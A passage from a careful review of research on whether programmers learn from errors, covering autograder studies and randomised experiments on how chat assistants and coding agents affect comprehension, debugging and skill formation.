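In *Do Developers Read Type Information?*, Flint, Dyer and Sharif (2026) ran an eye-tracking study of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with optional type annotations. They recruited 26 people, mostly undergraduates, and got usable data from 22. The participants summarised four programs and looked for bugs in four others. Only some of the programs had annotations. People didn't look at the relevant lines more often when there were annotations, and they rarely went back to them. They picked the right line to fix in 9 of 44 attempts with annotations and 12 of 44 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet 23 participants said that annotations helped them understand code.

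With so few people, the study could have missed a small effect, and an eye tracker can miss a quick glance. The bigger problem is that an annotation sits in the code whether or not anything is wrong, whereas feedback such as a type error appears when the programmer has made a mistake. Someone who never looks at the `-> None` in the first line of `nap` may still read the error that mypy produces using it. Flint and colleagues asked people to read code, not to repair type errors, so their results show little about what programmers learn from those errors.

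Type checkers also catch only some bugs. Flint and colleagues describe earlier research in which type checkers caught 60 of 400 bugs in JavaScript code, after the researchers had added type annotations by hand. Programmers would still need other ways to find most bugs, even if they learned everything they could from a type checker.

Rust would be a good language for testing whether compiler errors teach lasting skills. Its compiler enforces rules about which parts of a program may change or free memory, while C++ leaves many of these rules to the programmer. If people learn the rules by fixing Rust's errors, they should make fewer memory mistakes when they later write C++. Researchers would need to assign learners to Rust or another language at random, then test everyone in C++, because people who choose a strict language may already be more careful.

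### Trial and error with an autograder

Tests leave more room for guessing than compiler errors do, because a compiler error usually points to a line, while an autograder may return only a score. Suppose a student submits `nap` without the `await` and gets 7 out of 10. She doubles the number of seconds, resubmits and still gets 7. Then she notices an `await` elsewhere in the file, copies it in front of the call, gets 10 and moves on. Her function is now correct, but she may still believe that calling `trio.sleep(seconds)` itself pauses the function.

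This behavior is reasonable when submissions carry no penalty, results arrive in seconds and only the best score counts. A guess takes almost no time, while a diagnosis might take twenty minutes. Pettit and colleagues saw students resubmit unchanged code that they knew wouldn't compile, hoping Athene would give a different result. Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues, in *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity* (2021), quote a teacher who saw a student "simply clicking until green without even reading the question".

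Some courses limit the number of submissions or make students wait between them. Baniassad and colleagues had a 12-hour wait between grade requests in their third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia, but they still thought students were relying on the autograder instead of writing their own tests. In 2020 they tried a penalty instead. Whenever a pair of students submitted code that scored lower than before, the pair permanently lost half the difference from its final grade, so a fall from 89 to 87 took one point off. The instructors ignored each pair's worst fall.

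| | Autumn 2019, no penalty | Winter 2020, penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 163 | 137 |
| Average submissions per pair | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Pairs whose score fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Average grade | 92% | 82% |

In a survey, 83 students said they had tested their own code more. The median grade hardly changed, so the typical pair seems to have managed well without the extra submissions. But the average fell by ten points, which means that some pairs did much worse. Caution caused part of the drop, as twelve groups stopped at 90 to 95 per cent instead of risking a penalty, and one waited so long that it missed the deadline. Baniassad and colleagues suspect that the earlier grades had been too high because students could raise them by guessing.

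When the instructors introduced the penalty, they also dropped the 12-hour wait and the marks for test coverage, and supplied some basic tests. The 2019 figure includes submissions students made only to save work to a shared repository, so part of the fall may come from students saving their work elsewhere. No one tested the students later. Fewer submissions might mean that they thought harder about their code, or only that they were more nervous about submitting it.

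### Why checking feedback goes with higher scores

Zhang, Burte and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts*, looked at whether students open an autograder's feedback. They followed 199 students on an introductory Python course at five American community colleges. Each submission's feedback had its own web page, so they could log who visited it. Students never opened 28 per cent of these pages.

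Zhang and colleagues found that students who checked feedback more often tended to get higher project scores, with a correlation of 0.273. When students checked the feedback on an imperfect submission, their next one scored higher 38.46 per cent of the time, compared with 33.77 per cent when they didn't.

Effort could explain much of the correlation. The hours students spent on a project correlated more strongly with their scores (0.344), and students who spent more hours also checked more feedback. Someone who works on a project for ten hours will probably open more pages and score higher than someone who works for two, even if the feedback is useless. The number of checks was also almost perfectly correlated with the number of submissions (0.961), so a student who kept guessing until she passed would tend to have many checks and a high score.

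The comparison of consecutive submissions is more convincing because it looks at one step at a time. But students still chose when to check the feedback. They may have checked it when they had time to work properly and skipped it when a deadline was close. Opening the feedback page also doesn't prove that a student read it.

Even if checking did cause the higher scores, they would not show that students had become more skilled. Students were scored on the same projects they got feedback on, and they could resubmit as often as they liked until the deadline. To show learning, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to vary the feedback at random and then give everyone a new problem without feedback.

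### Repairing code and becoming a better programmer

Nearly all of this research compares one kind of feedback with another, such as a rewritten error message with the original. None of the experiments had a group that got no feedback. Denny and colleagues, for example, found no benefit from rewriting messages, but their students may have learned a great deal or very little from their errors with either wording.

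Experienced programmers seem to handle errors better. In *The Neglected Battle Fields of Syntax Errors*, Kummerfeld and Kay (2003) observed a small, varied group of students as they corrected syntax errors. Those with more programming experience had better strategies and understood the messages more deeply. They may well have learned this by repairing their own mistakes. But they had presumably also taken more courses and read more code, and people who couldn't cope with error messages may have given up programming before gaining that experience.

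Kummerfeld and Kay also found that beginners with a tool that explained the errors could be almost as efficient as more expert users. The tool is very unlikely to have given them the experts' understanding in that time, so a fast repair is poor evidence of skill. The same caution applies to most of the results on rewritten error messages, including the positive ones.

Programmers who write their own code don't diagnose every fault, and a comparison with people who use coding agents should take that into account. Most of the students who met the misspelled `sublist` got rid of the error and never found the cause. If an agent had repaired it, they would have lost only a chance to learn that they didn't take anyway. But an agent also takes away the many smaller errors that a beginner would otherwise deal with herself. Becker's students made roughly 190 to 265 errors each in four weeks, and nobody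 knows how many of them the students learned from.

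## Randomised experiments with chat assistants

People who use a chat assistant tend to encounter fewer errors, so chat assistants allow a more direct test of what programmers learn from errors. Researchers can give an assistant to a random half of a group, then compare what the two halves can do without it. Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the experiment closest to this design.

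### Two Trio tasks in 35 minutes

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers through a crowd-work platform and paid each a flat $150. All had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least once a week and had tried AI coding tools, but none had used Trio. Anthropic calls them "mostly junior" in its summary of the study, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the second was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone got starter code, web search and a short introduction to the relevant parts of Trio. Half of them also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant had access to their code and would write a complete solution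 on request, but they had to put the code into the file and run it themselves.

Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, covered debugging, code reading and concepts. Participants knew a quiz was coming, but they had been told to finish the coding as fast as possible.

In the first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent did so in the second, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. In the last pilot, several people without AI got stuck on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the main study included hints on string formatting and exception handling.

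### A gap of 15 points, or 17

The people without AI scored 4.15 points higher on average (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one such experiment in a hundred. If scores followed a bell curve, about 77 per cent of the people without AI would beat the AI group's average. The estimate is rough because each group had only 26 people. The usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for *d* of about 0.2 to 1.3, which ranges from a small effect to a very large one.

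The paper describes the gap as 17 per cent, but 4.15 out of 27 is 15.4 per cent. Anthropic's summary gives the averages as 50 and 67 per cent in its text, but its chart shows the second at about 65. A relative drop doesn't explain the 17 either, since a fall from 65 to 50 is 23 per cent. Shen and Tamkin's note on their February 2026 revision doesn't mention this figure. The discrepancy doesn't affect *d* or *p*, but "about 15 percentage points" is the safer description.

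The group with AI took about 23 minutes on average and the group without it about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.391). Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant, although it could have solved both tasks almost immediately.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin expected this, since both groups had read plenty of code but the people without AI had done more debugging. But they hadn't planned this breakdown, and there were only four or five questions of each kind, out of 14.

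The groups also differed slightly at the start. Six people in the no-AI group had full marks on a five-question test of async concepts, compared with three in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin adjusted for speed on the warm-up task, which barely changed the result (*d* = 0.725), but they don't report an adjustment for the async test. This difference in async knowledge could explain only part of the gap. If it had raised the scores of the three extra people with full marks by ten points each, it would account for about 1.2 points of the 4.15-point gap between the groups' averages.

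### Which errors people met

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and counted every error. The median participant got three errors without AI and one with it. Twelve people finished both tasks without getting any errors, and ten of them had the assistant.

Many of the errors had little to do with Trio. The most common kinds, `NameError` and `AttributeError`, usually came from mistyped names, and people corrected them quickly. Two other kinds required some understanding of async calls. One was the "never awaited" warning that the missing `await` in `nap` produces. The other was a `TypeError` that appears when a programmer gives Trio a coroutine where it needs an async function. Trio runs several functions at once through an object called a nursery, where this mistake is easy to make:

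```python
async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
    nursery.start_soon(nap(1))   # wrong: passes a coroutine
    nursery.start_soon(nap, 1)   # right: passes the function and its argument
```

The wrong line looks like an ordinary Python call. To see why it fails, a programmer has to know the difference between a function and the coroutine it returns when called. Participants without AI encountered many more errors of both kinds.

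The quiz's seven topics included when to use `await` and how to debug "never awaited" errors, so someone who had just dealt with that warning had in effect practised for the quiz. This makes it more plausible that encountering errors raised the scores. But the gap may also reflect something narrower than general debugging skill, because nobody had to find a fault in a different library.

### Six ways of using the assistant

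Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns:

| What they did | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the assistant debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
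| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The twelve people who relied heavily on the assistant for code or debugging averaged about 33 per cent. The other twelve AI users averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the group without AI. On these figures, the whole gap between the AI and no-AI groups comes from the half of the AI users who relied heavily on the assistant.

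The two people who scored 86 per cent let the assistant write the code, as the delegators did, but then asked it questions. A result from two people is tentative, but if it held up, people could learn a library well without encountering many errors, much as students learn from worked examples when they explain the steps to themselves.

Some AI users typed out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took longer and scored no better. The generation effect doesn't predict a benefit from retyping, because it applies to answers people produce themselves rather than copy.

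### Did fixing errors cause the learning?

Shen and Tamkin attribute the no-AI group's higher scores to encountering errors and resolving them independently. Anthropic's summary more accurately calls this a hypothesis, because the experiment randomly assigned access to the assistant, not the errors. Participants with the assistant also spent much less time actively coding. One of them wrote, "By using the AI assistant, I feel like I got lazy," and added that they had read the introduction to Trio less closely than they otherwise would have. Closer reading, more coding and more debugging could each account for some of the gap.

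Comparing people within the no-AI group wouldn't settle the question, because weaker programmers probably make more errors. Skill also seems to affect coding time. Within each group, people who spent longer coding scored lower, which Shen and Tamkin attribute to experienced programmers needing less time.

People who had the assistant debug their code scored 24 per cent, while those who fixed errors themselves scored 65 per cent, which seems to support the idea that people learn by diagnosing errors. In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the blogger jenniferplusplus argues instead that if errors taught people, the AI debuggers should have done best, because they met the most errors. Shen and Tamkin give no error counts for each pattern, but they report that the people who fixed errors themselves met many, so the AI debuggers may not have met the most. Even if they did, their low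 score would only be evidence against the idea that seeing errors is enough, because they left the diagnosis to the assistant.

However, the people with low scores may have understood less from the start. Someone who doesn't understand coroutines will write code that keeps failing and will keep asking for help. Cause and effect were also hard to separate for the students who kept rereading a compiler error. Four people followed this pattern, so one or two who were badly confused could produce most of the effect.

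The evidence about debugging questions is also thin. People who used a larger share of their queries for debugging scored lower (a correlation of −0.41, *p* = 0.043). But Shen and Tamkin counted only nine debugging queries in the whole AI group, compared with 79 requests for explanations and 51 for code. The four people in the debugging pattern made between 5 and 15 queries each, so at least 20 in total, and by that count most of their queries can't have been for debugging.

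Two later papers also distinguish what was randomised from what was not. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the average effect of having the assistant is causal, but the contrast between patterns of use is only descriptive. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that participants chose their own patterns. To isolate the effect of errors, researchers would have to randomise who encounters them, for example by planting faults in some of the assistant's code.

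### Objections to the comparison

jenniferplusplus objects that the experiment compared tools with no tools. The coding platform apparently had no code completion, so people without the assistant had to remember syntax that an ordinary editor would have supplied, and the time limit put more pressure on them. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison of times. It is less convincing as an explanation of the quiz scores, because stress would more likely have lowered the no-AI group's scores than raised them. But doing without tools may also have made people read and write more carefully. A developer with autocomplete and mypy might learn less from writing her own code than these people did.

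Shen and Tamkin don't name the platform, so nobody can check exactly what it offered. According to sicpers' *Opinionated Read*, other researchers can't reproduce the results without knowing details such as whether it had syntax highlighting or a debugger.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, argues in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that the experiment hid a real speed-up, because half of the AI users retyped some or all of the assistant's code, and the others were about 25 per cent faster than people without AI. Few developers would retype code at work. But people chose whether to retype, so once those who did are left out, the two groups are no longer a random split. The people who retyped may have been slower programmers anyway.

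The averages in this experiment don't support Goedecke's further argument that someone who learns less from each task could still learn more overall by doing more tasks. To match a score of 65 per cent, people who scored 50 per cent would have needed at least 1.3 times as many tasks, but they worked only about 1.1 times as fast. The people who delegated everything would have needed about 1.7 times as many tasks, but they worked about 1.3 times as fast. The speed-up could be far larger with a current coding agent.

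The most serious limitation is probably the timing of the quiz. Participants took it minutes after the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin didn't test them again, so the study doesn't show whether the learning lasted. The gap could have shrunk within a week as everyone forgot Trio, or grown if the people who had fixed errors remembered them better.

### Students who could not recall their own code

Nobody appears to have repeated the Trio experiment. But Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a gap of about the same size among computer science students at the University of New South Wales, and tested them again two days later. The students had 30 minutes for three short problems in C. One group could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, and the other could use Google with its AI features turned off. The researchers assigned students to the groups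 roughly at random, keeping the gender balance equal, and analysed 55 of the 59.

Afterwards, the students answered ten open questions without seeing their code. Some questions were about general programming concepts and others were about details of their own solutions. The students answered the same questions again online after 48 hours. Three markers scored every answer without knowing which group the student was in.

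| | ChatGPT | Google only | Effect size (Hedges' *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the C problems | 89% | 69% | 1.24 in favour of ChatGPT |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% | 0.71 in favour of Google |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% | 0.77 in favour of Google |
| Accurately recalled a line of their code straight afterwards | 48% | 85% | – |
| Accurately recalled a line after 48 hours | 45% | 65% | – |

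In the quiz two days later, 12 of the 29 students who had used ChatGPT couldn't recall any part of a line of code from their own submission, compared with one of the 26 others. The ChatGPT users also credited themselves with 45 per cent of the code they had submitted, while the others claimed 81 per cent.

Both groups forgot very little between the two quizzes, so the difference arose while they were working. But taking the first quiz may have helped participants remember the answers, and a first quiz after 48 hours might have given different results.

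Recalling a line of one's own code is also better evidence of code comprehension than of skill. The questions on general concepts are better evidence of skill, but Bergh and colleagues combine all the questions into a single score.

Time could explain much of this result, since the ChatGPT users worked for 16 minutes on average and the others for 24. Per minute of work, the ChatGPT users recalled slightly more, but that comparison favours them because students could have answered some questions from what they already knew. In the Trio experiment the two groups took about the same time, so shorter sessions can't be the main reason for the gap there.

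Errors may have mattered in Sydney too, but the study's design can't show whether they did. About half of the ChatGPT users pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution. The rest wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and colleagues don't compare how much the two groups remembered. One student tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking for questions and hints instead of solutions, but the conversation became repetitive and the student never reached the third problem.

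### Trials in which AI did no harm

An earlier experiment had results more favourable to AI. In 2023, Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions. Half of them could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that writes code from a description. Contractor and Reyes (2026) summarise the results, along with those of other trials, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. The children with Codex did much better during training (by 1.67 standard deviations). On an immediate test without it, they scored about the same as the others (61.3 per cent against 62.9). A week later they were ahead by 0.41 on modifying code, though the difference was marginal.

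Unlike the programmers who used Trio, these children had ten sessions instead of one and were learning basic Python, not the unusual rules of an async library. They also had to modify code by hand after each program, even if they had delegated that program to Codex, whereas the Trio programmers could finish a task and never look at the code again. The children in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study were also complete beginners, who according to cognitive load theory gain most from seeing solutions.

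Lehmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT to German university students who were learning Python, in two experiments with 107 and 69 people. Those who had used it scored higher on a later test taken without it (by 0.25 and 0.42), but neither difference was statistically significant.

A larger trial at the Technical University of Munich is harder to reconcile with Shen and Tamkin's results. Students on an introductory course spent 90 minutes on a Java exercise, also on concurrency, in which they split a sum across several threads. They had ChatGPT, no AI, or Iris, a tutor that gives hints. According to Iris' *Study Results*, a summary from the team that built the tutor, students averaged 72 per cent on the exercise with ChatGPT, 58 per cent with Iris and 30 per cent without AI. All three groups improved by about the same amount on a knowledge test and did about equally well on code comprehension.

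With around 90 students in each group, the researchers would very likely have detected a gap as large as the one in the Trio experiment. But they excluded 177 of the original 452 students, and if the exclusions removed different kinds of student from each group, the comparison is no longer properly random.

The students without AI presumably had the most trouble with the exercise, but they learned no more from it, perhaps because most of them never solved it. In the Trio experiment, by contrast, 22 of the 26 people without AI finished both tasks, so they had resolved most of their errors by the end. An error that a beginner never fixes may teach her little, especially if nobody explains it afterwards.

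The table puts these trials on one scale. A positive number means that people who had used AI did better on a test without it:

| Trial | People | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | −0.74 | Not tested |
| Bergh and colleagues | 55 students | −0.71 | −0.77 (48 hours) |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 69 children and teenagers | −0.05 | +0.41 (one week) |
| Lehmann and colleagues | 107 and 69 students | +0.25 and +0.42 | Not tested |
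| Munich, ChatGPT | 275 students across all groups | −0.01 | Not tested |
| Munich, Iris | (same trial) | −0.07 | Not tested |

Only the two negative results at the top are clearly distinguishable from zero. The tests also differ. Shen and Tamkin asked about concepts that people had just encountered for the first time, and Bergh and colleagues asked partly about the students' own code. Someone who lets an assistant do the work is most likely to miss these things, so a broader test of basic Python would detect less of the loss.

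People's reasons for using the assistant may matter as much as the test. Contractor and Reyes ran a trial with 211 undergraduates, who had to learn about an unfamiliar topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it. They used the same model as Shen and Tamkin, GPT-4o, and the same 35-minute limit, but got the opposite result. Students who were allowed AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, although the later difference was less certain (*p* = 0.068).

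Writing an essay produces no error messages, so using AI could not deprive these students of any. They also had less reason to hurry, because their pay depended partly on how well they did, whereas Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked for speed. Most of the students used the full 35 minutes. Of the students who used AI, 61 per cent used it only to help them understand or improve their own work, and 9 per cent used it only to do the work for them. Developers whose company rewards them for closing tasks quickly work in conditions closer to Shen and Tamkin's.

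These students also chose how to use AI, but some researchers have assigned the way of using it at random. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, in which learners had the same AI tool but some received prompts, guidance or a design that encouraged them to think for themselves. The added support raised later scores in four of them. In the Munich trial, one of the exceptions, students with the hint-giving tutor learned no more than students with ordinary ChatGPT.

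## Experiments with agents that edit the code

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did. An agent leaves people with less contact with the code and its errors. The few experiments with agents mostly measured what people knew about the code afterwards, and only one tested whether they could repair it alone.

### A game with two kinds of help

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) recruited 59 computer science students at two American colleges and analysed data from the 54 who passed attention checks. The students had been coding for about five years on average. After a 12-question quiz on web programming, they had up to 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. The game needed three files, for the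 page's structure (HTML), its appearance (CSS) and the rules of play (JavaScript).

Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned each student one of two tools, both running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was Aider, an open-source agent that edited the files directly. Students could accept or reject each edit and got a short summary of the changes. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code. It answered syntax questions with generic snippets of a few lines and refused to write parts of the game. Students with the chatbot wrote or adapted their own code, so they were more like the people in the Trio experiment who worked without AI than those who had an assistant.

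Agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They didn't know they would later have to answer questions about their code and extend it without the agent.

### What students knew about their own code

Each student answered 12 questions, which a language model had tailored to that student's files. They couldn't look at their code, apart from snippets in the questions. Agent users scored much lower overall (*d* above 0.80, *p* below 0.002), but the gap depended on the type of question:

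| Question | Agent | Chatbot | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on the second question, so agent users could barely recognise their own code. But the two snippets did the same thing, and a student could fully understand the game without remembering which one was in the file. The gap on the question about what a snippet is for matters more to someone overseeing an agent.

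The last type of question comes closest to testing diagnosis. In one version, students had to say what would happen if the status line's ID changed in the HTML while the JavaScript still used the old one. Agent users did as well as the others on these questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website worked. The first explanation isn't very convincing, because scores of about 75 per cent left plenty of room for a difference. But each student answered at most three questions of this type, so the experiment could have missed a modest gap.

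Chatbot users' games were less complete, which might have made their questions easier. Balepur and colleagues compared samples of questions from both groups and found no clear difference in difficulty. The gap also remained when they adjusted for how well each student had done on the game.

These results are about code comprehension, not skill formation, a distinction Balepur and colleagues also make. They didn't ask anyone to write or debug a different program. They designed the opening quiz so they could retest students in later studies, but didn't do so in this one.

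### Smaller gaps on other tests

Researchers have rarely tested people on code they wrote themselves. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) checked a review of 95 code comprehension experiments and found none that tested people on their own code. In their own experiment, 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted faults in both. Participants found 11 per cent more faults in the code they had written alone, and took 20 per cent less time.

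Finding faults is closer to an overseer's work than recognising a snippet is, and this gap looks modest. However, a large project takes much longer to reread than a single method. People who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) found no clear loss of understanding. Fifteen graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. This version of Copilot offered autocomplete, chat and edits inside the file. The students' code passed an average of 4.2 of 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. On questions about the application, they scored 52 per cent without Copilot and 48 per cent with it (*p* = 0.59).

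This result is weak evidence that Copilot did no harm. Fifteen people are too few to rule out a moderate loss of understanding, and everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application better, which could have hidden a loss. The students who understood more after using Copilot also looked back at code just after writing it far more often (10.8 times against 2.3), but they may simply have been more careful programmers.

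### Prior skill and finished code

Balepur and colleagues used regressions to see whether students' prior skill, as measured by the opening quiz, predicted their later scores. Each regression had this form:

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × tool + *b*₂ × skill + *b*₃ × (tool × skill)

Here "tool" is 0 for the agent and 1 for the chatbot, so the effect of skill is *b*₂ for agent users and *b*₂ + *b*₃ for chatbot users. Skill can therefore matter more with one tool than the other.

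Skill predicted comprehension in both groups, but it predicted the quality of the first game only among chatbot users, because nearly all agent users did well. A teacher or employer couldn't have identified the stronger programmers from the agent users' games alone, although the weaker ones understood less of what they had submitted.

Zic-zac-zoe may have been so easy for the agent that students' skill made no difference. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) reports that achievement in computer science did predict how well people built software by prompting alone, in an interface that hid all the code.

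### Why the groups extended their games equally well

In the last part of the experiment, students had 20 minutes to extend their own games by adding a win for occupying all four corners, colouring the symbols and adding a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot. The agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher, though they should have done worse if comprehension were all that mattered. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so the true difference could be substantial in either direction.

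Balepur and colleagues used a path model, which splits a difference between groups into separate routes, to explain this result:

| Route | Estimated effect of using the agent on the extension score |
|---|---|
| Better starting code | +17.7 points |
| Weaker comprehension | −20.4 points |
| Anything else | +6.5 points |
| Total | +3.8 points |

The code that participants started with mattered partly because of the marking. Six of the 12 rules counted as failed if the game had no turn-taking or no way to detect a win. A chatbot user who ran out of time on the first task could therefore start the second well behind. An agent user usually had a working game but had to find where to change it. One said that comments helped with this, but that "having not fully reviewed the code made it much harder to understand everything".

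The two routes are less certain than they look in the table, because Balepur and colleagues randomised the tool but not the quality of the starting code or how well students understood it. Students who understood their code may have been more persistent, for example, and the model's estimate of the benefit of comprehension would then include the effect of persistence. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that improving an agent user's comprehension would add 20 points.

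### Prompting and accepting edits

Balepur and colleagues compared the comprehension scores of agent users who worked in different ways. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory because there were only 27 agent users, and many appear in several rows of the table.

| What students did at least once | Students | Average comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | |
| Asked the agent to explain the code | 6 | 64% |
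| Copied the task's requirements | 25 | 65% |
| Asked the agent to fix a fault | 5 | 69% |
| Named specific code elements | 9 | 74% |
| **Edits** | | |
| Accepted edits automatically by sending another prompt | 6 | 62% |
| Rejected edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 66% |
| Accepted all edits at once | 20 | 66% |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 78% |

Balepur and colleagues write that students who copied the requirements understood least, but students who asked for explanations scored slightly lower. Nearly everyone copied at some point, so the copiers' score is close to an average for the whole group. The low score for explanations is surprising because two people in the Trio experiment who asked questions about generated code did best. With six students in one group and two in the other, chance could easily produce both results. The questions may also have differed. "First, explain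 the whole project" is much vaguer than asking why a particular line needs `await`.

Students who accepted edits file by file scored higher on the opening quiz than those who accepted them automatically (71 per cent against 60), which probably explains part of the difference in how well the two groups understood their code. A difference remained after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for quiz scores. Even the students who accepted edits file by file understood their code less well than the average chatbot user.

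### Which errors anyone saw

In *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the students worked in a browser-based editor with a live preview of the website and a console that displayed messages printed by their code. Balepur and colleagues mention no type checker or test suite for the students to run, and they hid the checklist they used for marking. The main sign of a fault was therefore a game that visibly went wrong. One agent user wrote, "Now there is a problem where it only shows player B."

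Aider edited files on request, and students could see which files it was changing and how many lines. Neither paper describes it running the game or reading an error in this set-up, so it was not a full coding agent that checks and repairs its own work in a loop. When something broke, the student had to notice it in the preview and report it. Students reported problems in only 4 per cent of the 152 prompts to Aider, perhaps because the code usually worked.

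Chatbot users had to diagnose more of the errors themselves. The chatbot could explain what an error message meant and suggest where to look, but it was instructed not to debug code or supply the exact fix. These students probably met more errors too, although nobody counted them. They also typed the code, decided how to organise it and spent longer on the task, so errors are only one possible reason why they understood it better.

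### An agent that runs the code

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenHands, an agent that edits code, runs it and uses the results to revise it. In April and May 2025, 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used a coding agent spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, in random order. They fixed bugs or added features in large existing projects, or wrote programs to collect and analyse data from the web. Chen and colleagues based the tasks on problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone.

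Students completed 60 per cent of tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25 per cent with Copilot (*p* = 0.02). A correct solution took 12.5 minutes of the student's time with OpenHands and 25.1 with Copilot. Including the time the agent spent working, a correct solution with OpenHands took 27.9 minutes, so students saved effort but did not finish sooner.

Much of the saving came from setting up the software and debugging. With Copilot, students ran the code themselves and saw any errors first. They might paste an error into the chat, but they still had to run the next command. With OpenHands, they tended to ask the agent to run the code and then explain what it had changed. Some still ran the code themselves and asked the agent about the errors.

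Fifty-five per cent of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although the overall preference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). One student said of Copilot that "it's the bad code and errors that helps me understand the changes". This fits the idea that people learn from errors, but it is one person's impression. Chen and colleagues didn't test what anyone understood or could do later.

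People can be wrong about how a tool affects them. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues, which *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) summarises, 16 developers thought that the AI editor Cursor had made them 20 per cent more productive, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. But the zic-zac-zoe students who said they understood their code tended to score higher, so Chen and colleagues' ratings are still somewhat informative.

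The most positive result with an agent also comes from ratings of confidence. In *Agentic Education* (2026), 27 people rated their ability to use the coding agent Claude Code before and after learning about it. Their average rating for correcting an agent that had gone off track rose from 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5. Correcting an agent may be a useful skill for an overseer, but the higher rating doesn't show that they could find a fault without the agent.

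### The missing `await` again

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) did test this, using a fault much like the one in `nap`. The participants were 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses who knew basic JavaScript. They had 90 minutes to build a website for enrolling in university courses, and were randomly split into three equal groups. The first group worked without AI. The second used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could merge the code it wrote into their files with one click. The third had the same tool, but had to explain each block of code to an AI judge before merging it.

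Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and planted a bug in each participant's code by removing `await` from the calls that saved an enrolment and deleting the code that handled failed saves. A new course appeared on the screen but vanished when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the bug.

| | Average building time | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88 minutes | 18 of 26 (69%) |
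| Unrestricted AI | 48 minutes | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI with required explanations | 65 minutes | 16 of 26 (62%) |

This is the strongest evidence so far that people who let AI write their code may be unable to diagnose faults in it. But when time ran out, everyone with AI had finished the website, while people without AI had met only 42 per cent of its requirements and so may have had less code to search. Sankaranarayanan confirms that all the AI users had a working enrolment system before the fault was added, but doesn't confirm this for the group without AI.

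The two AI groups make a fairer comparison because both had finished websites. Requiring explanations raised the repair rate by 38 percentage points, which suggests that people can learn to diagnose a fault in generated code without having written it. However, the AI judge asked specifically how the code handled "state updates", the part of the website that the planted fault broke. One sample explanation that met the judge's standard described what `await` did. Some participants had therefore practised for this particular fault and might have done worse with a different one.

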